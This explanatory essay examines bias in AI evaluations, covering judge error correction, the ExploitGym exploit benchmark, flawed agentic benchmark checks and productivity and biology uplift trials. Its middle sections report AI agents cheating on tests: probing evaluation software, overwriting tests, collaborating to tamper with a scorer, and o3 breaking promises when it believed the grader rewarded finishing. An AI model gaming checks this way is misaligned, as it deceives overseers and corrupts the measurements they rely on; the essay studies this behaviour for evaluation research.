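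Even a judge that is equally accurate on two systems can compare them wrongly. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which half of each system's responses are harmful and the judge is right about 80% of them for both systems, yet it flags 46% of the first system's responses as harmful and 60% of the second's. These figures imply that it catches 76% of the harmful responses from the first system, with a false alarm rate of 16%, and 90% from the second, with a false alarm rate of 30%. The reported harm rates differ because the judge misses more harm in the first system and raises more false alarms in the second, even though its overall error rate is the same for both.

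### Correcting the judge with human labels

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend measuring the judge's errors separately for each system, which few studies do. In the example, the evaluators could draw 200 responses at random from each system and ask people to label them without seeing the system's name or the judge's verdict. If the people make no mistakes and the samples are typical, the results will be:

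| Human label and judge's verdict | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, judge called it harmful | 36 | 28 |
| Harmful, judge missed it | 4 | 12 |
| Harmless, judge called it harmful | 8 | 8 |
| Harmless, judge called it harmless | 152 | 152 |

The judge's sensitivity is then 36/40 = 0.90 for A and 28/40 = 0.70 for B, and its specificity is 152/160 = 0.95 for both. Running the misclassification formula backwards for each system gives:

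- System A: (0.22 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.17 ÷ 0.85 = 20%
- System B: (0.18 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.70 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.13 ÷ 0.65 = 20%

The false difference disappears. If the evaluators instead pooled the two samples and used the average sensitivity of 0.80 for both, they would get 22.7% and 17.3%, and the gap would grow from 4 points to more than 5.

The same labels can be used in a second, generally more precise calculation. For A, people confirmed 36 of the 44 responses that the judge called harmful and found harm in 4 of the 156 that it passed. Applying those shares to all of A's responses gives (36/44) × 22% + (4/156) × 78% = 20%. For B, the same calculation gives (28/36) × 18% + (12/164) × 82% = 20%.

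Correcting the judge's result makes it less precise. The 95% interval for the corrected difference runs from about −6 to 6 percentage points, wider than the misleading interval around the judge's raw result. The 400 human labels alone would give an interval of about −8 to 8, so the judge's verdicts still add information. Quadrupling the number of labels would narrow the corrected interval to about −4 to 4. Detecting a difference of one or two points requires a great many human labels or a judge that makes very few errors.

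To save effort, evaluators may ask people to check only the responses that the judge flagged as harmful. In the example, people would confirm 180 of A's responses and 140 of B's, giving corrected rates of 18% and 14%. The gap would still be 4 points, because nobody would check the 20 harmful responses that the judge missed in A or the 60 it missed in B. Similarly, medical committees that review only the events that local doctors suspected cannot find the events those doctors missed.

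The sample also has to come from the systems under comparison. A judge's published error rates are usually measured on responses from other models, and Eiras and colleagues show how much those rates can change when only the style of the responses changes. Evaluators would need new labels after each round of safety training, particularly if the training rewarded responses that a similar judge rated highly.

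### Human raters who know the system

All of these corrections assume that the human labels are correct. If the labellers know which system wrote each response and hope that the new system is safer, they may excuse its borderline answers. The correction would then carry their bias into the final result, and the human review would make that result seem more reliable than it is.

No published experiment seems to measure this bias directly by asking people to score the same responses for harm with and without the system's name. The label experiments described above used model judges and measured agreement or creative quality. Gupta and colleagues studied safety verdicts, but those also came from models, and they varied the consequences rather than the name. It is encouraging that Eiras and colleagues' annotator was consistent across styles, but that test changed the wording, not what the annotator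 knew about its source.

Medical trials give only a rough idea of how large the bias could be. In trials where both blinded and unblinded assessors scored patients, the unblinded assessors exaggerated the benefit of treatment, with an average ROR of 0.71. If raters favoured a new AI system to the same degree, a true harm rate of 20% would appear as about 15%. But that ratio comes largely from surgical and device trials with highly subjective outcomes. Safety raters may have less hope that the new system will do well, clearer rubrics or less room for judgement, although those who work for its developer might have stronger hopes than a hospital nurse has for a treatment.

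The missing experiment would be inexpensive compared with a medical trial. Researchers could take responses from two systems, randomly assign each rater to see true system names, false names or no names, and compare the difference in the systems' ratings under each condition. The false names would separate the effect of the name from the effect of the writing. Including both clear and borderline responses would also show whether the bias is larger when raters have more room for judgement, which medical trials have struggled to establish.

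Raters may recognise a system even when its name is hidden. In Chae and colleagues' experiment, ten models made selections of text that none of them had written, and a simple statistical classifier correctly identified the model behind a selection 51% of the time, against 10% by chance. Full responses contain many more clues. Evaluators can check for this by asking raters to guess the system after scoring, much as patients guessed their treatment in the blinded trial of renal denervation. Guesses no better than chance would suggest that the blinding worked. Better guesses would be harder to interpret, because a rater might correctly infer from a harmful answer that it came from the less safe system.

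## Automatically verified outcomes such as exploit success

A rater who recognises a system may score it more kindly, but a program that compares two strings of characters gives the same result whichever system produced them. Evaluators can rely on automatic checks of this kind when success leaves something that a program can test:

- To test hacking ability, they hide a random string, called a flag, where a system can reach it only by breaking the target's security. The system succeeds if it submits the right string.
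- A crash detector runs a program on an input that the system has written. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes CyberGym, a collection of 1,507 past software flaws in which the input must crash the flawed version of a program but not the repaired one.
- A test suite runs the system's code on prepared cases and compares the results with the correct ones.
- A proof checker confirms that every step of a proof in a formal language follows from the rules of logic.

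Automatic verification leaves almost no room for judgement in scoring, but people still decide what to test and what a pass means. Even a flawless formal proof is of little use if someone mistranslated the problem into the formal language.

### What counts as success in ExploitGym

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents, models that use tools to work through multi-step tasks, can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Its 898 tasks are based on real flaws in ordinary programs, Google Chrome's JavaScript engine and the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. In each task, the agent receives the flawed program, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. The agent must then capture a flag, which shows that it ran code with privileges it should not have been able to obtain.

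Academic researchers designed the benchmark and the methods. Staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, who co-authored the paper, commented on the design, arranged access to their models and helped run some of the experiments. The people running the comparison therefore knew which model was which, and some of them worked for the companies being compared.

An agent may capture the flag by exploiting a different, easier flaw in the same program, so capturing it is not enough to count as success. Wang and colleagues also had AI judges read the record of each run and decide whether the agent had used the intended flaw. The table shows the results for the two strongest models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

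| Tasks counted | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag captured through any flaw | 226 | 210 | 1.08 |
| Flag captured through the intended flaw (main result) | 157 | 120 | 1.31 |
| Main result, Linux kernel only | 12 | 22 | 0.55 |
| Main result, still successful with standard defences switched on | 45 | 21 | 2.14 |

Whether a model captured a flag is not open to dispute, but the size of Mythos Preview's lead depends heavily on which flags count. Wang and colleagues have good reasons for their choice of main result, since it makes the models attempt the same thing and defenders often need to know how serious a particular flaw is. However, they also regard success on the kernel as an especially important sign of advanced ability, and GPT-5.5 leads on that measure, although the counts are small.

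The two models differ by only 16 captured flags, so more than half of the 37-task lead in the main result comes from the judges' verdicts. Two of the researchers checked the judges by labelling 58 runs. The judge based on GPT-5.5 matched their labels on all 58, and the one based on Claude Opus 4.6 matched on 56, both times wrongly accepting an attack that had used an unrelated flaw. For most models, both judges scored every captured flag and people settled the disagreements. For the two models that Wang and colleagues tested in collaboration with Anthropic, including Mythos Preview, only the Claude judge scored the captured flags.

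The Claude judge accepted 2 of the 28 attacks that it should have rejected, or 7%. If it made errors at the same rate on Mythos Preview's 226 flags, the misclassification formula puts the true number of successes at about 152 rather than 157. At an error rate of about 24%, the upper end of the 95% interval, the number would be 136. That is still more than GPT-5.5's 120, so the judge's errors could have inflated Mythos Preview's lead but probably do not explain all of it. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, because Mythos Preview solved 66 tasks that GPT-5.5 did not, while GPT-5.5 solved only 29 that Mythos Preview did not.

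Other choices affect the score before any check runs. Each model had one attempt at each task and a limit of two hours. Wang and colleagues later extended the limit to six hours for Mythos Preview but not for GPT-5.5, and Mythos Preview kept succeeding well past the two-hour mark. They also switched off the companies' safety filters to measure what the models could do. With OpenAI's default filters on, all of GPT-5.5's attempts were blocked, so the same check would have given it 0 instead of 120.

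Wang and colleagues did not restrict the benchmark to exploitable flaws, and they told Epoch AI that perhaps 60% to 70% of the included flaws allow an attacker to run code. Mythos Preview's 157 successes are therefore 17% of all tasks but about 27% of those estimated to be possible. Counting only the possible tasks does not change the comparison between models, but it does change how close they appear to the maximum possible score.

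### From a verified exploit to a practical gain

A captured flag proves that an agent could exploit a vulnerability it already knew about. A real attacker must also find the vulnerability, and a defender mainly wants to find it first. Epoch AI examined the public evidence on agents' ability to find and exploit vulnerabilities.

Epoch AI combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks into one index of how well models exploit known flaws. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5). Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was a clear advance in exploiting known flaws.

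The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret, because no benchmark for this was still hard enough to distinguish the best models. Epoch AI instead counted the serious vulnerabilities recorded for 21 organisations. The count was 142% above its 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May, just after Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations to secure their software. These are countable events, but Anthropic's programme also included up to $100 million in credits for using the model. More searching with an older model might have produced much of the increase. Unequal effort is a form of performance bias, which more accurate counting would not remove.

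A result from curl, a widely used program, suggests a smaller gain. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than earlier AI tools at finding problems. This opinion was unblinded and concerns one unusually well-audited program, so it is weak evidence about software in general. Epoch AI thinks the practical advantage probably lies in fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws are serious, since a model that can build a working exploit can confirm that a suspected flaw is real. A fairer test would give an old and a new model the same budget to search the same code, and count the confirmed flaws.

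### Checks that give the wrong answer

An automatic check can itself be wrong. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, distinguish two ways a benchmark for agents can fail. A benchmark lacks outcome validity if a pass does not mean the agent completed the task. It lacks task validity if an agent can complete the task without the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure, or cannot complete it despite having that ability.

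Zhu and colleagues turned these ideas into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and applied it to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws in outcome validity and seven in task validity. They measured some of the errors experimentally and used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, a test of whether agents can attack websites.

| Benchmark | Fault | Error in the score (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | An agent that does nothing passes the tasks that are meant to be impossible | 38 too high |
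| KernelBench | Tests of code for graphics chips vary the numbers but not the shape of the data | 31 too high |
| CVE-Bench | The check accepts signs of an attack that did not happen | 33 too high |
| WebArena | The check ignores irrelevant text and accepts some empty answers | 1.4 to 5.2 too high |
| OSWorld, browser tasks | Websites changed after the benchmark's release | 28 too low |
| SWE-Lancer | Agents can overwrite the tests | Up to 100 too high |

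The SWE-Lancer figure describes possible rather than observed agent behavior. Most of the figures also concern a single system's score rather than the difference between two systems' scores. A faulty check that errs equally often for both systems would usually make them look more alike, just as an inaccurate but blinded doctor makes two treatments look more alike.

Some faults do change how agents rank. The agent that did nothing scored 38% on τ-bench's airline tasks, ahead of an agent based on GPT-4o at 35%. Zhu and colleagues also cite research on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems with a test suite for each. The tests passed enough faulty solutions to make 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions wrong.

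These errors are easier to fix than a biased assessor's. If the evaluators kept the outputs, anyone can rerun the check, find the fault and correct every past score, whereas a doctor's impression of a patient five years ago is much harder to re-examine.

### Checks that are too narrow

A test suite that works perfectly may still cover only part of what users want. Code that produces the right results may be hard to read, lack documentation or break another part of the program. *Research Update* (2025), from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared test results with a fuller review of the same code. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the tests written by the projects' developers 38% of the time (±19 percentage points).

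METR staff then reviewed 15 of the solutions by hand, four of which had passed the tests. None was ready to use. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of the four, compared with 1.3 hours to do a typical task from scratch. The sample is small, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written the code, so they may have looked harder for faults.

METR (2026) addressed both weaknesses in a larger study. Four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written solutions to problems in SWE-bench Verified and 47 human-written solutions that the projects had previously accepted. METR did not tell the maintainers whether an AI or a human had written each solution.

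The maintainers accepted 68% of the human solutions, although the projects had once accepted all of them, which shows how much opinions on code can vary. To judge the AI systems more fairly, METR divided each system's acceptance rate by 68%, so that a system matching the human solutions would score 100%. On this scale, the systems' acceptance rates averaged 24 percentage points below their automatic test scores, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

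The second study differed from the first in more than blinding, so we can't credit blinding for its better result, in which about half of the solutions that passed the tests were acceptable. Its problems were much smaller, with human solutions that changed about 17 lines of code instead of more than 500. METR also told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which had been a fault in all four passing solutions in 2025. Blinding may also have been imperfect, because a maintainer could remember a human solution.

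A gap of 24 points affects a comparison between systems only if it differs between them. METR found signs that it does, since GPT-5's code was of substantially lower quality than that of Anthropic's models. A comparison based on tests alone would miss that difference and favour GPT-5. METR also found that acceptance rates were rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but this result was uncertain and shrank when METR included only models that were the best at their release.

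Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that developers often write tests to confirm one specific change, so the tests may reject a different solution that works just as well. METR's small check for this error found only one problem out of 27 where maintainers would have accepted a solution that the tests rejected. Contamination is the more serious problem with SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommends abandoning the benchmark because it is increasingly contaminated, meaning that models may have been trained on its problems or their solutions. If one model was trained on more of them than another, its lead could reflect memorization instead of skill, even if every test is correct.

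A narrow check therefore makes the same compromise as counting deaths in a painkiller trial. METR's approach of adding a blinded review of a sample seems better than choosing one kind of outcome, because it shows how much the two kinds of outcome differ for each system.

### Systems that aim at the check

Unlike a tumour that a radiologist will measure, an AI system can change its behaviour to suit an automatic check, and developers often train systems by rewarding them for passing similar checks.

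The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, looked for cheating in its hacking tests, where agents must capture a flag within stated rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as reaching the goal through an action that is outside the task's scope or that the rules forbid. Examples include searching the internet for the solution and probing the evaluation software for the answer. Every model that AISI tested for cheating tried it at least some of the time.

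The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives the rates of attempted cheating in 475 runs of each model: 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. The highest and lowest of these differ by 5 percentage points, with a rough interval of 1 to 9 if the runs are independent. AISI reviews the runs by hand so that successful cheating does not inflate its published scores. The true rates may be higher because the language model AISI used to detect cheating may have missed some cases.

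Unequal rates of cheating can bias a comparison of objective scores even when nobody makes a biased judgement. Suppose two coding systems each truly solve 400 of 1,000 tasks. The tests pass every correct solution, but they also pass 10% of system A's wrong solutions and 30% of system B's, because B learned during training to exploit weak tests. The recorded scores are 46% for A and 58% for B. B's odds ratio for failure relative to A is (42/58) ÷ (54/46) = 0.62, although the true value is 1. This false advantage is about as large as the average one that unblinded doctors gave to new treatments in the 2012 review of double scoring (0.64).

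Removing the cheating brings judgement back. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, it tried to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. The estimate depended on how METR treated those runs:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Time horizon (95% interval) |
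|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours (5 to 40) |
| Leave them out | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

The tests were automatic, yet the choice of rule changed the result by a factor of more than 20. None of the rules is clearly right. Counting a cheating run as a failure is too harsh if the model could have solved the task honestly. Leaving those runs out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym worked together on ways to fool or tamper with its automatic scorer, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

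### Whether a system's beliefs about the grader change its behaviour

Someone who reads the record of a run can see cheating, but will find it harder to tell whether a system behaves well because its developers want it to or because it expects a grader to reward it. Both motives lead to the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separated these motives by changing what a model believed about its grader.

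Researchers trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one set, OpenAI's automatic grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while the company's leadership wanted honesty. In the other set, these were reversed. The documents described only what the grader rewarded and what the leadership wanted, never how a model should respond, so the copies had no example to imitate.

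Both copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool in a coding task, although breaking the promise would let them finish the task. Højmark and colleagues did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved early and late in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for output that a grader scores highly.

| Version of o3 | Promises broken, grader believed to reward finishing | Promises broken, grader believed to reward honesty | Difference (points) |
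|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 |

An evaluator comparing the two versions could reach opposite conclusions from the same outcome. If both versions believed that the grader rewarded honesty, the late version would look more honest, because it broke 9% of its promises and the other version broke 24%. If both believed that the grader rewarded finishing, the late version would look much less honest, because it broke 87% and the other broke 40%. A more objective measure would not resolve the conflict, since whether a model used the forbidden tool is already a matter of record.

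Results from the study's other experiments count against the possibility that the late version had just absorbed the documents better. These experiments tested harmless preferences about coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Højmark and colleagues set the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European law against each other in every possible pair. On average over 14 tests, the models sided increasingly with the grader during training, while the results for pairs without the grader changed comparatively little. A general increase in suggestibility should have affected all the pairs.

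Højmark and colleagues also tested the method on models whose target they knew, by training three versions of an open model to please the grader, users or the leadership. The method usually identified the right target, but the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four main tests. They attribute this to weak training of that version, which is plausible but means that the method has not been shown to work equally well for every target.

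The o3 results come from versions without safety training, so they do not show how the released model would behave. The evidence for an increase in siding with the grader was also mixed on two of the four main tests. Even so, the experiment shows that a system's expectations can affect an outcome that requires no judgement to score.

Blinding patients deals with a similar problem in medical trials. The equivalent here would be to hide from a system what the evaluators are scoring, or that they are scoring anything. That is difficult because models can recognise a test. In some of Højmark and colleagues' examples, a model told the grader's preference directly treated it as a trap and did the opposite. Partly for this reason, the researchers changed the models' beliefs through training instead.

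### Unequal tuning

A researcher who invents a method usually knows which arm of the comparison uses it. They may spend weeks tuning it but run the rival method with settings from an old paper. An automatic score will accurately show that the new method did better, but part of the difference will come from the extra tuning. This is performance bias, like the extra care that unblinded staff may give patients on a new drug.

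The size of the effect depends on how much the settings matter and how many the researcher tries. Suppose two methods are equally good, and each method's scores are normally distributed across settings with a standard deviation of 1 point. On average, the best of 20 settings will score about 1.9 points above the mean, and the best of two about 0.6 points above it. A researcher who tries 20 settings for their own method and two for its rival will therefore find an average advantage of about 1.3 points. Repeating both winning runs would give the same result, because the differences in score come from the settings themselves.

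*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) shows this pattern in language model training. An optimizer is the procedure that adjusts a model's internal numbers as it learns. Researchers have proposed many replacements for the standard one, AdamW, and reported that they train models considerably faster. When the study compared 11 optimizers after carefully tuning each one, most of the apparent advantages disappeared. The best alternatives gave only modest speed-ups, which shrank as models grew, to 1.1 times for a model with 1.2 billion parameters.

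The study attributes many of the earlier claims to insufficient tuning but does not establish why the tuning was insufficient. Researchers may have favoured their own methods or reused familiar settings for AdamW without thinking. Either would bias the result, but only favouritism depends on knowing which method is which. The study also found that the order of the optimizers often changed during training, so early comparisons could mislead. Choosing when to compare two optimizers gives an analyst the same freedom as choosing between deaths at 30 days and deaths at a year.

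Equal treatment can be hard to define. In ExploitGym, every model received the same instructions except Mythos Preview, which had an additional file of guidance that may have given it an advantage. But Wang and colleagues also warn that a single set of instructions may suit one model better than another. Giving each model the same budget for tailoring its instructions would be fairer than using identical wording or letting each developer decide how much tailoring to do.

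*Automating ML for Science* (2026) tests whether agents can improve published machine learning methods by comparing their results with what tuning the existing method's settings alone can achieve. An improvement no larger than the one from tuning is not evidence of a better idea. A separate agent uses the standard scoring program to score the results on data that the tested agent cannot access, and another agent inspects each run for gaming.

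### The biases that remain

Automatic checks remove assessor bias from the scoring of each result, but they leave or introduce other ways for one system to gain an unfair advantage.

| Source of bias | Effect of an automatic check | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| An assessor favours one system | Removed from the score, unless people or model judges must rule on some runs | Hide the system's name when ruling on those runs |
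| The check makes more errors for one system | Remains | Have blinded reviewers examine passes and failures from each system |
| One system gets more tuning, time or attempts | Remains | Set equal budgets in advance |
| A system games the check or behaves differently under it | May increase | Isolate the scorer and inspect the runs |
| Evaluators choose the most favourable measure | Remains | Choose the main measure before seeing results |
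| Evaluators exclude some runs | Remains | Fix the rule in advance and report the result under other rules |

Blinding is therefore still useful for the decisions people make around an automatic check. A reviewer can usually decide whether an agent cheated, or whether it used the intended flaw, without knowing which company made the agent. Evaluators could also agree on how to treat doubtful runs before anyone has seen which system has more of them.

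## Unblinded AI trials that measured both kinds of outcome

People in a trial of AI assistance know whether they have it, because no dummy chatbot could pass for a real one. Some of these trials recorded both opinions and objective outcomes, such as how long a task took or whether a laboratory experiment succeeded.

### What developers believed and what the clock showed

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct comparison. It describes a METR trial of 16 software developers working on large open-source projects to which they had contributed for an average of five years. METR paid them $150 an hour.

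Each developer listed real tasks that needed doing and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided, for each task, whether the developer could use AI. The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without it, averaging two hours each. When they could use AI, they mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They logged their time on every task, and after the trial each estimated how much AI had changed their completion times overall.

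| Source of the figure | Change in completion time with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | −39% |
| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' forecasts before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' estimates after the trial | −20% |
| Logged time | +19% (+2% to +39%) |

The developers thought AI had made them faster, but it had made them slower. The logged figure comes from a regression that allows for the expected difficulty of each task:

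log(time) = α + β·AI + δ·log(forecast time without AI)

Here AI is 1 if the developer could use it and 0 if not, and the change in time is e^β − 1. The adjustment matters because random assignment happened to put slightly harder tasks in the AI group. Without the adjustment, the averages differ by 34%.

The developers' estimates and the logs measure the same quantity, so the comparison is unusually direct. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the developers believed they needed about 80 minutes with it, while the logged times imply 119. The ratio of believed to logged time is 0.67, or 0.58 to 0.78 across the interval for logged time. That range is well below 1, whereas the interval for the slowdown only just excludes zero, so the gap between believed and logged time is much more certain than the slowdown.

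The logged times were also self-reports, but they were accurate. On tasks with usable screen recordings, the slowdown was 24% by the developers' logs and 25% by the length of the recordings. The developers reported their minutes well but still misjudged the effect of AI. Logging minutes leaves little room for judgement, especially when the screen is being recorded. To estimate the effect of AI, developers had to guess how long each task would have taken under the other condition, which they didn't observe.

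The developers were too optimistic about AI in general but had some idea of where it would help most. Becker and colleagues found no slowdown on the tasks where developers had forecast the largest time savings, and larger slowdowns on tasks where the forecast savings were smaller.

### What the contrast cannot show

The trial had no blinded arm, so it cannot show how much of the error came from knowing about the AI. People may be bad at estimating time savings from any tool. They may also confuse ease with speed. Some developers said that working with AI took less effort, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial. Self-report is also just one kind of subjective outcome. An outside assessor who scored the finished code would have different information and perhaps no stake in the answer, so the ratio of 0.67 is weak evidence about how biased unblinded assessors are.

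Knowledge of the treatment could also have changed how long the tasks took. Several developers said that taking part had sometimes led them to use AI more than was productive. This would be performance bias, and it would affect even accurately measured times. Becker and colleagues found no clear difference in slowdown between developers who said they had used AI as normal and those who said they had experimented with it or used it as much as possible.

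Developers could also have used AI to do more within each task, such as writing extra tests. They wrote 47% more code per forecast hour when AI was available, though chance could explain the difference (P = 0.16), and longer code is not necessarily better. Those who said AI had expanded their tasks were slowed less than the others, which counts against this explanation.

Unfinished tasks probably explain little of the slowdown. Developers failed to complete seven tasks in the no-AI condition and six in the AI condition. Among developers who completed all their tasks, the slowdown was 21%.

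### How selection affected the follow-up

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial. The new data cover more than 800 tasks. Returning developers took 18% less time on tasks with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

METR considers these figures unreliable estimates of the true effect, mainly because the people and tasks most likely to benefit from AI were missing. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably led more developers to refuse.

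Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would each take an hour without AI. AI halves the time for 40 of them and does nothing for the other 60, so it saves 20% overall. If the developer keeps half of those 40 out of the trial, the measured saving will be only 12.5%. This error can occur even if every logged time is correct and the randomization works perfectly, because the tasks are held back before they enter the trial.

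Some selection also happened after randomization, because some developers were less likely to finish tasks when they could not use AI. One finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. If developers abandoned the hardest of these tasks, the remaining ones would be unusually quick, and the trial would underestimate the benefit of AI. Patients who leave the control arm of a medical trial can bias its results in a similar way.

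An outside analysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), tried to estimate how much selection could matter. Using assumptions deliberately chosen to favour a large effect, it estimated a speed-up of 20%, compared with 6% in METR's data as a whole. Selection may also have affected the first trial, though less severely. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes holding back tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI.

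Timing also became less objective. Developers who gave a task to an AI agent often worked on something else while they waited. If someone spends 10 minutes instructing and checking an agent that runs for 40, the task could count as 10 minutes or 50. Until a clear rule settles this, the recorded time depends on how each developer chooses to count.

Partly because of conversations with participants, METR believes AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025. That is plausible given how much the tools improved, but the first trial shows why such conversations cannot establish the size of the gain.

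### Self-reported speed in safety decisions

AI developers also use self-reports to judge whether a model could greatly accelerate AI research, which some treat as a safety risk. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, which describes the model's abilities and safety tests, Anthropic reports a survey of 18 technical staff, mostly recruited from the heaviest internal users of its coding tool. Their median estimate was that the model had doubled their productivity, and the mean was a 220% increase. Anthropic had decided in advance that a median below a threefold boost would count as evidence against a dangerous level of acceleration.

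A 100% gain in productivity means doing the same work in half the time. If the staff were as over-optimistic as the developers in METR's first trial, the true gain would be about 34%. This correction is only an illustration, since the staff used a later model on different work. An optimistic bias would make this safety test stricter, because the true figure would be further below the threshold than the reported one.

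Bias could also have worked in the opposite direction. Anthropic asked the same staff whether the model could completely automate a junior researcher. If half had said yes, Anthropic could not have ruled out the risk on this test, so employees who wanted a smooth release would have had a reason to say no. None of the 18 thought the model had reached the relevant danger level, though two called it a near-complete replacement for an entry-level researcher, with significant caveats.

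METR still considers surveys useful because they are cheap and can address questions that are otherwise hard to study. In its 2026 survey, METR asks separately about speed and the value of the work, since finishing more low-priority tasks may increase someone's speed more than the value of their work.

### Laboratory success

Researchers study biological "uplift", the extra ability that people gain from AI, because a model that helps a novice do useful biology might also help someone make a weapon. Active Site, a research organisation, ran the largest laboratory trial, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on harmless tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet,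 and the other half could also use the leading models of mid-2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

The participants knew which arm they were in, but the assessors did not. Two coordinators collected the samples under coded names and mixed the arms together before passing them on. The coordinators had no part in designing the study, scoring the samples or analysing the data. Laboratory instruments also produced most of the measurements, so the assessors had little to judge.

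Blinding still protected decisions about the analysis. After the study had ended but before unblinding, the researchers lowered the standard for success on one task because they had given participants too little material to meet the original standard. If they had known the results by arm, they could have chosen a standard that favoured the answer they wanted.

The main outcome was success in all three core tasks. Four of 77 people with AI achieved this (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 without it (6.6%), a risk ratio of 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62). Nine successes are too few to estimate the relative benefit precisely. Forecasters had expected rates of 27% with AI and 12% without, a ratio of 2.25, which is inside the interval. But the absolute gain they expected, 15 percentage points, was clearly too high, since the trial's rough interval runs from a loss of 9 points to a gain of 6.

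People with AI did somewhat better on the more common outcomes. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, an odds ratio of about 1.8 with a rough interval of 0.9 to 3.5. The difference was statistically significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session. After seeing the data, Hong and colleagues fitted a model to all five tasks together and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely (0.74 to 2.62). People with AI also did better at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, but that count overstates the evidence because the same people appear in many of the steps, and those who pass a late step must already have passed the earlier ones.

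Between the second week and the last, people with AI came to think it had helped them less, while those without it increasingly thought it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Unlike METR's developers, the AI users became less enthusiastic with experience, perhaps because a failed experiment is harder to overlook than a task that took too long.

The controls increasingly believed they were missing something, but there is little sign that this discouraged them and so made AI look better. The two groups reported similar frustration and effort, and almost equal numbers fell short of the attendance requirement (12 without AI and 13 with it).

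### Written plans and on-screen tests

In other trials, people write a plan and experts score it. *Uplift*, a blog post, describes an OpenAI trial from early 2024 with 50 biology PhDs and 50 students. All had internet access, and half also had an unrestricted version of GPT-4. Experts scored the plans on five measures, including accuracy and completeness, and OpenAI concluded that the model gave "at most a mild uplift".

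Anthropic found a larger effect with newer models. In its 2025 trials, people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), each group had 8 to 10 members and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Anthropic reports that people with Claude 4 models, especially Claude Opus 4, scored much higher than those with only the internet and made substantially fewer critical errors. The Future of Life Institute listed no such trial by the six other developers it examined.

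The 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a similar trial with PhD biologists who had no weapons expertise. They had 16 hours to write a protocol for recovering a virus, and graders checked it for 18 critical failures, any of which would make the procedure fail.

| Group | Size | Average critical failures, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
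| Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview working alone | 5 | 4.0 |

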